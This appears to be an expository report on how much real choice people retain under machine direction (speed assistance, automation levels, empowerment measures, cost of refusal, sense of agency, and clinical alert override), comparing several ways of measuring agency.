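# How much choice people keep when machines direct them: advice, reported refusals and enforced orders

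## What it means for a machine to direct a person

A machine directs a person when it works out what the person should do next and conveys it as a suggestion, a warning or a command. Satellite navigation directs drivers, prescribing software directs doctors, and handsets direct the people who fetch goods in warehouses. These machines differ greatly in how much room they leave a person to do something else, and a single piece of car equipment can cover almost the whole range. The difference often has nothing to do with how sophisticated the machine is.

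### A car that knows the speed limit

Speed assistance is in-car equipment that detects the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. Engineers and regulators call it "intelligent speed assistance" or "intelligent speed adaptation". It reads road signs with a camera, looks up the car's position on a digital map, or does both, and compares the limit with the car's speed. Its response depends on how somebody has set it up. *Preliminary Results from the Danish ISA Project Spar paa Farten* (Agerholm, Tradisauskas and colleagues, 2007) lists the possibilities: the equipment can warn the driver, record the violation, make the accelerator harder to press, or make speeding impossible.

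*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021), which sets technical requirements for speed-limit equipment in new cars, describes one form of warning in detail. A light flashes within 1.5 seconds of the car passing the limit. If the driver carries on, a sound follows, after six seconds for a slight excess and after three for a speed 30 per cent over the limit. The sound must stop within five seconds, to limit annoyance. A driver who waits for it to end can stay at the same speed, and the warning does not start again until something changes, such as the car dropping below the limit and then exceeding it again.

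At the next setting of intelligent speed assistance, the accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot. The driver can override it by pressing slightly harder, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. A related version slows the car automatically, but the driver can override it by pressing the pedal a little further.

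The reporting setting records speeding but does not act on the pedal. In the Danish project, a voice warned drivers who went more than 5 km/h over the limit and repeated the warning every six seconds. From the third warning on, the equipment counted penalty points, with more points for more serious violations. Each point took 7 euro cents off a discount that started at 30 per cent of the driver's insurance premium. *Pay as You Speed, ISA with incentive for not speeding* (Lahrmann, Agerholm and colleagues, 2012) describes the same arrangement in a field trial with 153 drivers. Kullgren (2019) describes a similar Swedish system for customers of the insurer Folksam. It gave only visual warnings and counted every time the driver exceeded the limit. Drivers who sped for less than 1 per cent of their driving were offered up to 30 per cent off the premium.

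At the last setting, the engine delivers no more power once the car reaches the speed limit, however hard the driver presses the accelerator. European law does not allow the mandatory equipment to do this. Drivers must be able to override every type and switch it off for the rest of the journey, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a safety group in Brussels.

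All four settings can use the same camera, map and calculation that the car is going too fast. Trials have measured how much drivers slow down under these settings, which is a separate question from how each setting affects the driver's choice.

### Three parts of agency

In the rest of this report, agency means a person's capacity to choose between real options for their own reasons and to have the choice take effect. People usually count the feeling of being in control as part of agency too. In ordinary life, that feeling accompanies having options and having choices take effect so reliably that people rarely distinguish the three. When a machine directs a person, some of these can easily be present without the others.

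Suppose a plant operator's screen announces that an automatic shutdown will begin in two seconds and shows a cancel button, but the message takes three seconds to read. The operator has the option to cancel, and no rule forbids it. But the shutdown begins before they can finish reading, so their choice has no effect.

Suppose a driver new to a car with a resisting pedal thinks the pedal won't go any further and eases off. She could have overcome the resistance by pushing slightly harder, but she would tell an interviewer that the car gave her no choice.

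The reverse case matters more for judging evidence. A man who never wants to speed drives a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. The limit never stops him from doing what he wants, so after several months he honestly rates himself on a questionnaire as fully in control. But his answer is a poor guide to what he could do if he wanted to accelerate past a swerving lorry. Anyone who measures agency only by asking people how they feel will rate this design far too highly.

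The phrase "for their own reasons" matters because people can follow a machine without thinking, even when they are free to refuse. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a driver might brake to 30 on a motorway because the car's camera read a sign on the slip road. He could have kept his speed, but he didn't consider whether the reading was right. European Commission rules leave room for such errors. Speed assistance must identify the correct limit over at least 90 per cent of the distance in a real-world driving test, so a system can pass while showing the wrong limit, or none, for up to a tenth of the way. The same regulation keeps the driver responsible for obeying the actual limit. Drivers are therefore sometimes right to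 refuse the machine, and a design that makes refusal hard also makes it hard in those cases.

### The working parts of a control design

A control design is the arrangement by which a machine directs a person: the instruction, the ways to refuse it, who learns of a refusal, and what happens as a result. Refusal, or non-compliance, means not doing what the machine instructs, whether or not the person intends to defy it. For example, the equipment would register a refusal even if a driver simply didn't hear the beep.

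The first question about any such design is who proposes the action. In all four versions of the car, the equipment proposes it, using a number from a road authority. The wording of a proposal is a poor guide to its force. Advice is an instruction that the person may ignore without penalty or report. An order is an instruction presented as binding, whether or not anything enforces it. "Turn left now" sounds like an order, but it is advice when it comes from a navigation system. In the Danish cars, the first two warnings were free and the third cost the driver money, although the voice used the same words and tone for all three. For insurance purposes, the first two were therefore advice and the third was not.

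Machines also differ in how much effort it takes to refuse them. An override is an action a person takes to set aside the machine's instruction or intervention. A soft stop is an interruption that the person can get past with some effort, such as a harder push, a click or a typed reason. The person may also have to repeat the override. Under the European rules, the driver may switch speed assistance off, but it comes back on every time the driver starts the car, so someone who never wants it has to switch it off again on each trip.

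The third component is who learns of the refusal and what happens as a result. Non-compliance reporting permits refusal but records it and shows the record to someone else, and it can exist without any instruction. In their experiment, Agerholm and colleagues gave one group of drivers the voice without penalty points, while another group accumulated penalty points with the display and the voice switched off. Designers can therefore fit a car with either the warning or the reporting alone, which is a good reason to describe them separately. The European regulation, by contrast, bars the equipment from keeping or transmitting data on particular speeding incidents beyond what its own functions or other EU vehicle-approval rules require.

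The last question is whether the person can refuse at all. A hard stop is a block that the person cannot get past within the system. An enforced order is one that the machine itself prevents the person from refusing.

| Setting | Who proposes slowing down | Effort of refusing | Who learns, and what follows | Can the driver refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The equipment | A few seconds of noise | Nobody outside the car; nothing | Yes |
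| Resist | The equipment | A harder push on the pedal | Nobody outside the car; nothing | Yes |
| Report | The equipment | Almost none | The insurer; a smaller discount | Yes |
| Prevent | The equipment | No effort is enough | There is no refusal to report | No |

Effort and consequence add up to the cost of refusal. Write *e* for the effort, *p* for the probability that a refusal brings a penalty, and *F* for the size of the penalty, with everything in the same unit. Then

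cost of refusal = *e* + *p* × *F*.

For the resisting pedal, *e* is small and the equipment adds no penalty. (The police may still fine the driver for speeding, as they could without the device.) For the Danish cars, *e* is close to zero, *p* is close to one from the third warning on, and *F* is 7 cents times the number of points. The discount could not go below zero, so a driver with a half-yearly discount of, say, 140 euros would use it up at 2,000 points. Until the next half-year, the equipment would still report every violation to the insurer, but the driver would lose no more money.

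The formula does not cover the preventing setting, where a person cannot refuse and so there is no penalty for refusing. Setting the penalty to infinity would assume that prevention is just a very steep penalty, which is one of the points in dispute.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to grade the division of labour between people and machines is in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people on the surface could control underwater vehicles equipped with sensors and mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's senses and reach to a place too distant or dangerous to visit. Some of the work of controlling one could go to a computer, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels to describe how much. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016), Sheridan recalls that they did so to counter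 the common habit of talking as if a system was either automated or not.

The scale has ten steps, here in paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Sets out the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Sets out options and suggests one | Chooses and acts; may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects one action | Carries it out, or doesn't |
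| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the person agrees | Approves |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it, and performs it unless the person stops it | Vetoes |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Merely hears about it |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Hears about it by asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report | Hears about it if the computer so determines |
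| 10 | Determines whether to act, and acts without regard to the person | Has no part; the computer ignores them |

The person can stop the action at both level 5 and level 6, but at level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. This difference matters little for an alert operator with time to spare, but for one who is tired or has forty other alarms on the screen, level 6 is much closer to level 7.

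Later writers have reworded the levels, sometimes in ways that change their meaning. In Dawes (2020), the computer suggests a particular option at level 3 and selects the action at level 4. In the version on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, the computer ranks the alternatives at level 3 and recommends one only at level 4. At level 6, Sheridan and Verplank had the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop the action, whereas the SKYbrary version allows only a restricted time for a veto. The shutdown with the two-second cancel button would fit SKYbrary's wording but not Sheridan and Verplank's, so what it means to say that a system "operates at level 6" depends on the version used.

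### Four stages of a task

A single number also can't show that a machine may do one part of a task entirely and another part not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system is described by four values instead of the single value on the older scale. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

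The stages distinguish a system that only watches and calculates from one that takes over the controls. In speed assistance, the camera and the positioning receiver gather information, the analysis compares the car's speed with the limit, the decision is that the car should slow down, and the action is slowing it. Under the warning setting, the equipment handles the first two stages, proposes a decision at the third, and leaves the fourth to the driver. Under the resisting setting it takes part in the fourth stage, and under the preventing setting it takes that stage over completely.

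### Where a reported refusal fits

In the reporting setting, the equipment gathers the information, analyses it and proposes slowing down, and the driver either slows down or doesn't. That is level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale, depending on the wording. The setting has the same value as the warning setting on each of the four stages, but only in the reporting setting does ignoring the voice have consequences for the driver.

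The same applies outside cars. Two warehouse handsets might show a worker the same instruction to go to aisle 14 next. If the worker goes to aisle 9 instead, both handsets calculate a new route, but the second also records the detour on a list that a supervisor reads before deciding whom to keep on. Both are at level 4 because they select an action that the worker may or may not carry out, but few people who had worked with both would call them equivalent.

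The scales rank who decides and who acts, and they include only two parties, the computer and the person. At levels 7 to 9 the computer reports to the person on what the computer did. In a design that reports refusals, an outsider learns what the person did, and the scales have no level for that. They also have no level for an order that the person must carry out by hand, under threat. From level 5 upward the computer performs the action itself, which made sense for a mechanical arm on the sea bed but makes less sense for a machine that needs a person to do the physical work.

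This complaint seems fair once designers use the scale to judge how much control a person keeps, because what it omits then matters. Sheridan has answered a related complaint, that the levels gave no guidance on how to design systems, by saying that the 1978 report never intended them to. That seems right, and the scale did what it was built to do, which was to show that automation comes in degrees. But people did carry it into design. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's human-factors design standard, includes a table of automation levels from high to low.

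Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single dimension, on which more automation must mean less human control, and proposes two separate axes so that a design can score high on both. This helps with the resisting pedal, where the car does a lot and the driver can still overrule it with one foot. It helps less with the insurer, because a single axis for human control still combines the effort of refusing, the exposure to someone else's judgement and the bare possibility of refusal, which can move in opposite directions. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that outcomes probably depend on more than such processing. A penalty, for example, can change what the driver does without changing what the driver perceives or how the driver analyses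 it.

The omission can even reverse the ranking. A car that slows itself until the driver presses slightly harder on the accelerator belongs around level 6, because the machine acts and the person vetoes. The reporting car belongs at level 3 or 4, so its driver keeps more control according to the scale. Yet nobody ever knows when the driver of the self-slowing car refuses. Refusing in the reporting car takes no effort, but the driver loses part of a discount that may be the reason they can afford the car.

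## Ways to measure the choice that remains

Four other measures might show how much choice the reporting car leaves its driver, which the automation levels can't determine. Researchers could count the moments when a person's answer changes the outcome, count the outcomes the person can bring about, work out what the person loses by refusing, or find out how far the person feels in control. These measures often give different results for the same machine.

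### Answers that change the outcome

In computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute, an oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, writes down a question and receives an answer from an outside source, the oracle. The theory studies what the program can do with the answer, not how the oracle arrives at it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) put a person in the oracle's place. The designer writes the program and the person supplies the answers, which the program has to work with even if they are wrong or inconsistent over time.

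Plenty of software asks questions whose answers make no difference. Chiodo and colleagues define a "real query" to exclude these. A question is a real query if the person can answer it in more than one way and the answers do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. A box with only an OK button fails the test because it allows only one answer. A form that asks whether a customer prefers email or post, but sends an email in either case, fails because both answers lead to the same output.

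The power to stop the program doesn't count. In the model, a person can answer any question with an emergency stop, and the program then halts and produces nothing. But Chiodo and colleagues leave that possibility out when they work out whether a query is real. They distinguish three arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
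- **Endpoint action:** the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as an example. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner shows one route, which the driver can accept or reject. Under endpoint action, it shows several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver types that they want to visit their sibling, then answers questions about when they are travelling, what they need to bring and who is coming along. Later questions depend on earlier answers, and the planner may recommend the train or a different day. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the person's agency increases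 as the planner relies more on such questions.

The definition exposes sham consultation well, which is one reason they propose it to lawmakers. But counting real queries is harder than it looks, because whether a question gives someone a choice can depend on what else the program asks. Suppose a program has to guess a number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. This is not a real query, because *n* could still be any whole number after the answer. It then asks whether *k* is even. This query is real, because the answer now settles whether *n* is odd or even. Without the question about *m*, the question about *k* would rule nothing out either.

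The number of queries is also a poor guide to the amount of choice. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes. Chiodo and colleagues point out this equivalence and add that a person can manage the questions but not the list. A real query can even work against the person who answers it. If the planner sends everyone who asks for the fast route down the slow one, the branches still lead to different outputs. Chiodo and colleagues call such deliberate inversion immoral, but their definition does not rule it out.

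A more serious problem is that the model covers only what happens inside the machine's own process. It puts a route planner that shows a driver a single route in the lowest of the three arrangements, alongside processes that a person can only shut down. Yet the planner is only giving advice, and the driver can ignore it and go anywhere.

The same problem affects a case that Chiodo and colleagues analyse, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. They class it as trivial monitoring, because the safety driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise alter the car's decisions. But somebody holding a steering wheel can do far more than stop a process. This driver lacked time and attention. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, predicted a collision at 1.5 seconds and warned the driver at 0.2 seconds, which is about as fast as a person can react.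 The driver had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The count of real queries would be the same if the warning had come five seconds earlier.

When the output is the car's speed, the count distinguishes speed assistance that prevents speeding from equipment that warns, resists or reports. With equipment that warns, resists or reports, pressing the accelerator above the limit is a real query because it affects whether the car speeds up, but if the equipment prevents speeding, pressing harder at the limit changes nothing. Reporting a violation to an insurer doesn't change the count.

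### Outcomes within reach

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the channel capacity from someone's actions to the states that follow. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably get through a line. Here the sender is the person, the line is the world with the machine in it, and the message that arrives is the resulting state. If *a* is an action and *s′* a later state, then

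empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s′*|*a*) log₂ [ *p*(*s′*|*a*) / *p*(*s′*) ],

where the sum runs over all actions and states, and *p*(*s′*) is the overall probability of a state when the person picks actions with probabilities *p*(*a*).

The maximum covers every way the person might choose. Empowerment therefore depends on what somebody could do rather than what they actually do, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states explicitly. A driver who never wants to speed still loses empowerment when somebody fits a speed limiter.

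When each action has a definite result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same state.

If a car can reach 160 km/h and its speeds are divided into eight bands of 20 km/h, the driver has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of choice. On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, a limiter leaves four bands, or 2 bits. Equipment that reports speeding leaves all eight bands, or 3 bits, as do a warning and a pedal that resists being pressed.

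So empowerment, like the count of real queries, drops only at prevention, but the size of the drop depends on the road's speed limit. With a limit of 40 the limiter leaves 1 bit, and with a limit of 20 it leaves none. A limiter that removed only the top band would leave log₂ 7, or about 2.8 of the original 3 bits.

Empowerment can also account for unreliable controls. Suppose no pedal position stalls the car, but the engine fails and stalls it on one journey in four, whatever the driver does. The driver's empowerment is then three-quarters of 3 bits, or 2.25 bits.

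The result for reporting holds only over a short period. Suppose the driver makes two journeys, and a report of speeding on the first leads the authorities to suspend the licence before the second. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole sequences of states, and the same can be done here:

- With no equipment, there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs of speeds, or 6 bits.
- With reporting and suspension, a lawful first journey leaves eight speeds for the second, and a fast one leaves no second journey. That gives (4 × 8) + 4 = 36 sequences, or about 5.2 bits.
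- With the limiter, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, or 4 bits.

Measured over two journeys, the threat of suspension reduces the driver's empowerment, though less than the limiter does. Anyone who uses empowerment to argue that reporting leaves choice untouched therefore has to say how far ahead they measured it.

The calculation can also include money. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that the agent's starting budget covers. If driving in the top two bands costs 60 euros in penalties, a driver with 50 euros has six bands left, or about 2.6 bits, while a driver with 500 euros still has all eight, or 3 bits. It seems right that the same equipment should leave these two people with different amounts of choice. However, the score depends only on whether the budget covers the penalties. A driver with 61 euros scores the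 same as one with 500, although speeding would take nearly everything the poorer driver has.

A score in bits also includes differences that nobody cares about. If the driver of the limited car can choose from 16 colours of cabin lighting, the number of reachable outcomes rises from 4 to 64. That is 6 bits, twice the score of an unrestricted car with a plain white lamp. More generally, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a machine that maximises a person's empowerment can rank an interface full of irrelevant options above one that lets the person reach every goal they might have. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) sets out one remedy, which is to measure influence only over the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, though somebody then has to decide which parts those are.

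Heitzig and Potham base their measure on a list of goals. For each goal, they take the probability *C* that the person would reach it if they tried, and then calculate log₂ Σ *C*^ζ. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, two goals that each have an even chance add 0.25 each to the sum, while a single certain goal adds 1. Goals that are not on the list, such as changing the cabin lighting, add nothing. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that this score correlated with empowerment, but the scores they compared agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

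Even the goal-based score weights every goal on the list equally, so accelerating to avoid a swerving lorry counts the same as arriving five minutes early.

### What refusing costs

The cost of refusal can be set against how much a refusal matters to the person. Write *g* for what somebody would gain by refusing. With effort *e*, penalty probability *p* and penalty size *F* as before, a person who weighs these things refuses when

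*g* > *e* + *p* × *F*.

In this invented example, people's gains from refusing are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If people lose *c* by refusing, everyone with a gain above *c* refuses, which is (100 − *c*) per cent of the group. The average value of being able to refuse, counting zero for those who comply, is (100 − *c*)² / 200.

| Design | *e* | *p* | *F* | Cost of refusal | Share who refuse | Average value of being able to refuse |
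|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Soft stop | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 40.5 |
| Soft stop, report, moderate penalty | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 18 |
| Soft stop, report, heavy penalty | 10 | 0.5 | 180 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Hard stop | – | – | – | No payment is enough | 0% | 0 |

This measure falls well before anything prevents a refusal, and it falls faster than the refusal rate. Under the moderate penalty, the average value of being able to refuse drops by almost two-thirds, from 50 to 18, because those who refuse now incur the penalty and the rest have stopped refusing. Yet 60 per cent of people still refuse, which a manager might cite as proof that the workforce is free to do so.

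Counting refusals can show whether people found it worthwhile to refuse, but not whether they had the choice. In the last two rows nobody refuses, so a log of refusals would be empty under both designs. But a driver taking a man with a heart attack to hospital might gain 500 by refusing. Under the heavy penalty she would refuse, pay 100 on average and still be 400 better off, while under the hard stop she couldn't refuse. If one person in a thousand is in her position, the two designs differ by one refusal in a thousand cases, which a short trial could easily miss.

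The same design can also affect people differently. If a penalty of 60 hurts a poorer group as much as 120 would hurt the group in the table, the poorer group's cost of refusal is 70 rather than 40, and 30 per cent of its members refuse rather than 60 per cent.

The inequality assumes that people know the costs and compare them, and often they don't. Someone with automation bias follows the machine even when refusing is free and worthwhile, so people will refuse advice less often than the formula predicts. People act on the costs they believe they face, so a driver who thinks the resisting pedal won't go any further acts as if the effort were infinite.

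### Feeling in control

Researchers can ask people how much control they feel, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. Many psychologists therefore add an indirect measure called intentional binding. When somebody presses a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than an equal gap between events they only observed. The idea is that the press and the tone seem closer together because the person feels that they caused the tone, so researchers take a shorter judged gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

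In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this method to test how automation affects the feeling of control. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised an aircraft in a simulator. On each trial another aircraft appeared on their path, and the participant or the automated system had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message announced whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between the button press and the message.

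The computer always detected the conflict, but who did the rest of the work varied across four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the participant chose the heading, entered it and engaged it. At the second, the computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it. At the third, the computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button to engage it. At the highest level, the computer did everything, and the participant watched a light come on. After the nine trials at each level, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

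Estimates of the delay grew longer with each step up in automation, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a gradual loss of the sense of agency. Automation level accounted for 69 per cent of the variance left after setting aside the other factors in the design (*F*(3,36) = 26.2, *p* < 0.01). Ratings fell at every step, and automation level accounted for 79 per cent of the equivalent variance in them. Within each person, longer estimates went with lower ratings. The average correlation was −0.84, though each person's correlation rests on only four points. At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

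The highest level has a flaw. Participants pressed nothing and only judged the gap between a light and a message, but moving a finger may by itself alter how people perceive time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Intentional Binding*. In their first experiment, 40 people either pressed a key that changed the colour of a symbol or watched a symbol appear and change colour. They underestimated the gap by 0.149 seconds when they pressed the key and by 0.079 seconds when they only watched. The larger underestimate after a key press is the usual binding effect.

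In their second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the symbol stayed white until the key press turned it yellow. In the other, the symbol had already been changing colour at random, so its last change seemed to have nothing to do with the key. People felt responsible for the colour change only in the first condition, but the underestimates were almost the same, at 0.131 and 0.143 seconds. A Bayesian analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the result, favoured no difference by about seven to one.

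This undermines the top step of the flight experiment more than the others, because at the three lower levels everyone pressed the same button and the estimates still differed. But attention could explain those differences too. Gutzeit and colleagues mention a theory that people miss some of the passing time when a task takes up their attention. Choosing and entering a heading takes more attention than approving one, so the busier participants might have given shorter estimates regardless of how much control they felt.

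Researchers also disagree about whether binding has anything to do with intention. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (Buehner, 2012) found that mechanical causes also produce binding, and concluded that it comes from seeing one event cause another. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt, and found equal binding whether they pressed a button or watched a virtual hand press it. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) could not repeat that result in any of three experiments with 26 people each. In the first, people judged the gap as 271 milliseconds on average when they acted and 335 when they watched the virtual hand. In the third, which followed the original procedure most closely, the figures were 378 and 410. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention does matter.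 They could not establish why their results differed from the earlier ones, but they suspect the equipment that tracked people's hands.

It is also unclear whether binding and ratings measure the same thing. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested 78 people and found no significant correlation between the strength of a person's binding and how much agency they reported. This does not directly contradict the −0.84 in the flight experiment, because Berberian and colleagues followed the same person through different conditions, while Dewey and Knoblich compared different people. Binding could in principle track changes within one person and still be useless for ranking people. A 2026 experiment on joint action, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, found that binding reflected the sense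 of agency when two people worked together but not when a person worked with a computer.

The ratings are probably the better evidence of the two, but they also have a weakness, because participants in the simulator knew exactly what the computer was doing. Someone who has only watched a light come on and then rates their part in the manoeuvre as zero may be stating a fact about the set-up rather than describing a feeling.

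### Four measures on one task

The flight experiment is simple enough to apply all four measures to. Suppose the scroll wheel has 32 settings, including the current heading, and accepts any of them at the two levels where the participant uses it. The entries for felt agency are the results Berberian and colleagues report, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Who does the work | Real queries | Empowerment | Refusing the computer's heading | Felt agency |
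|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses, enters and engages | 1 | 5 bits | No heading to refuse | Highest |
| Computer chooses; participant enters and engages | 1 | 5 bits | Turn the wheel elsewhere | Lower |
| Computer chooses and enters; participant engages | 0 | 1 bit | Don't press the button | Lower again |
| Computer does everything | 0 | 0 bits | Impossible | Lowest |

Real queries and empowerment fall most when the participant loses the scroll wheel. The participant can still refuse easily at that point by not pressing a button, and refusal becomes impossible only when the computer does everything. Felt agency drops earlier, as soon as the computer proposes a heading, even though the participant can still reach every heading that was available before.

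That early drop could mean that people feel a loss that isn't there, or that the formal measures omit something real. A person who enters somebody else's heading no longer has to come up with reasons for it, and agency includes acting for one's own reasons, which neither bits nor real queries measure. The second reading seems at least as plausible, but with thirteen people and a rating scale from 0 to 3, the evidence is weak.

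Suppose a supervisor receives a list of every time a participant rejected the computer's heading. For a single manoeuvre, the real queries and the bits stay the same, and only the participant's risk in refusing increases. The experiment by Berberian and colleagues had no such supervisor, so it gives no estimate of how reporting affects the feeling of control.

Some research suggests that instructions weaken people's sense of agency. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (2022) reports an experiment where binding was stronger when people freely chose one of four keys than when a person or a humanoid robot told them which to press. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) cites a study in which people felt less agency when somebody coerced them into an act than when they chose it freely. The people who gave the orders also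 felt less agency than when they acted on their own.

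## Advice that can be ignored

Advice leaves every option open, but people can still fail to use those options. Some dismiss advice without reading it and others follow it without checking it, and in both cases they no longer act for their own reasons.

### From suggestion to act

Two things come between a machine's calculation and a person's act. A display determines what the person sees, and the person then weighs the suggestion against what they already thought. When the advice is a number, researchers can measure the weighing. They record the person's first estimate *I*, show the advice *A*, and record the final estimate *F*. Then

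weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

Suppose a pathologist thinks that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a machine's estimate of 60 and settles on 45. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the machine's estimate, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the machine's.

People move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, according to earlier work reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54 per cent of the way. Rosbach and colleagues consider it rational to move about halfway when the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. That makes sense if the adviser is about as accurate as the person, because averaging two independent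 estimates tends to cancel part of the error in each. Advice from a much more accurate adviser deserves more weight.

The formula doesn't show how a person reached their final figure. A pathologist who looks at the image again and one who averages their first estimate with the advice to save time can both score 0.5.

### Overriding by habit

Many hospital systems interrupt doctors with an alert when they prescribe a drug that could react badly with another the patient takes. The doctor can override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a finding by Phansalkar and colleagues that override rates for these alerts ranged from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports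 that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts in 2020, or 92.2 per cent.

These rates exaggerate how much advice doctors reject. An override means only that the doctor went ahead with the prescription, and an alert may recommend watching the patient or changing the dose rather than stopping the drug. In Medina, the most common reason for overriding was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33 per cent, followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended", at 27.1 per cent. So in about 60 per cent of overrides, the doctor claimed to be doing what the alert recommended. But doctors can pick the first plausible reason out of habit too, and their choice doesn't prove that anyone monitored the patient.

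Doctors may also be right to override most alerts. The same review describes an academic medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. A doctor who overrode 92 per cent of the alerts might have overridden exactly the insignificant ones, while another with the same override rate who chose at random would have dismissed three or four of the four that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to show 75 per cent fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

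Alert fatigue makes the second doctor more likely. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines it as a combination of high override rates and a gradual shift from deliberate to habitual thinking. A doctor who reads dozens of irrelevant alerts learns that reading them rarely changes anything. She starts to click before she has finished reading, and eventually she clicks as soon as the box appears. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding becomes automatic, and clinicians miss the true alerts among the false ones.

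The doctor doesn't deserve much of the blame for this. If she took ten seconds to read each of 48 alerts, she would spend eight minutes per admission to find the four that mattered. But the habit of dismissing alerts unread makes it harder for her to act on her own reasons when one of the four arrives, because she never considers changing the prescription, even though she still could.

The evidence that more alerts cause more fatigue is weaker than the override rates might suggest. In British hospitals, Slight and colleagues found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses assessed their own vigilance, and the study surveyed them only once. Busy wards could both produce more alerts and tire nurses more.

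Individual hospitals have tried remedies such as ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber tends to override and stops showing them. The software treats past overrides as evidence that the prescriber considers those alerts unimportant. If many of those overrides were habit, the software will hide alerts that nobody ever evaluated.

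### Following wrong advice

People can also trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, where somebody acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where somebody misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

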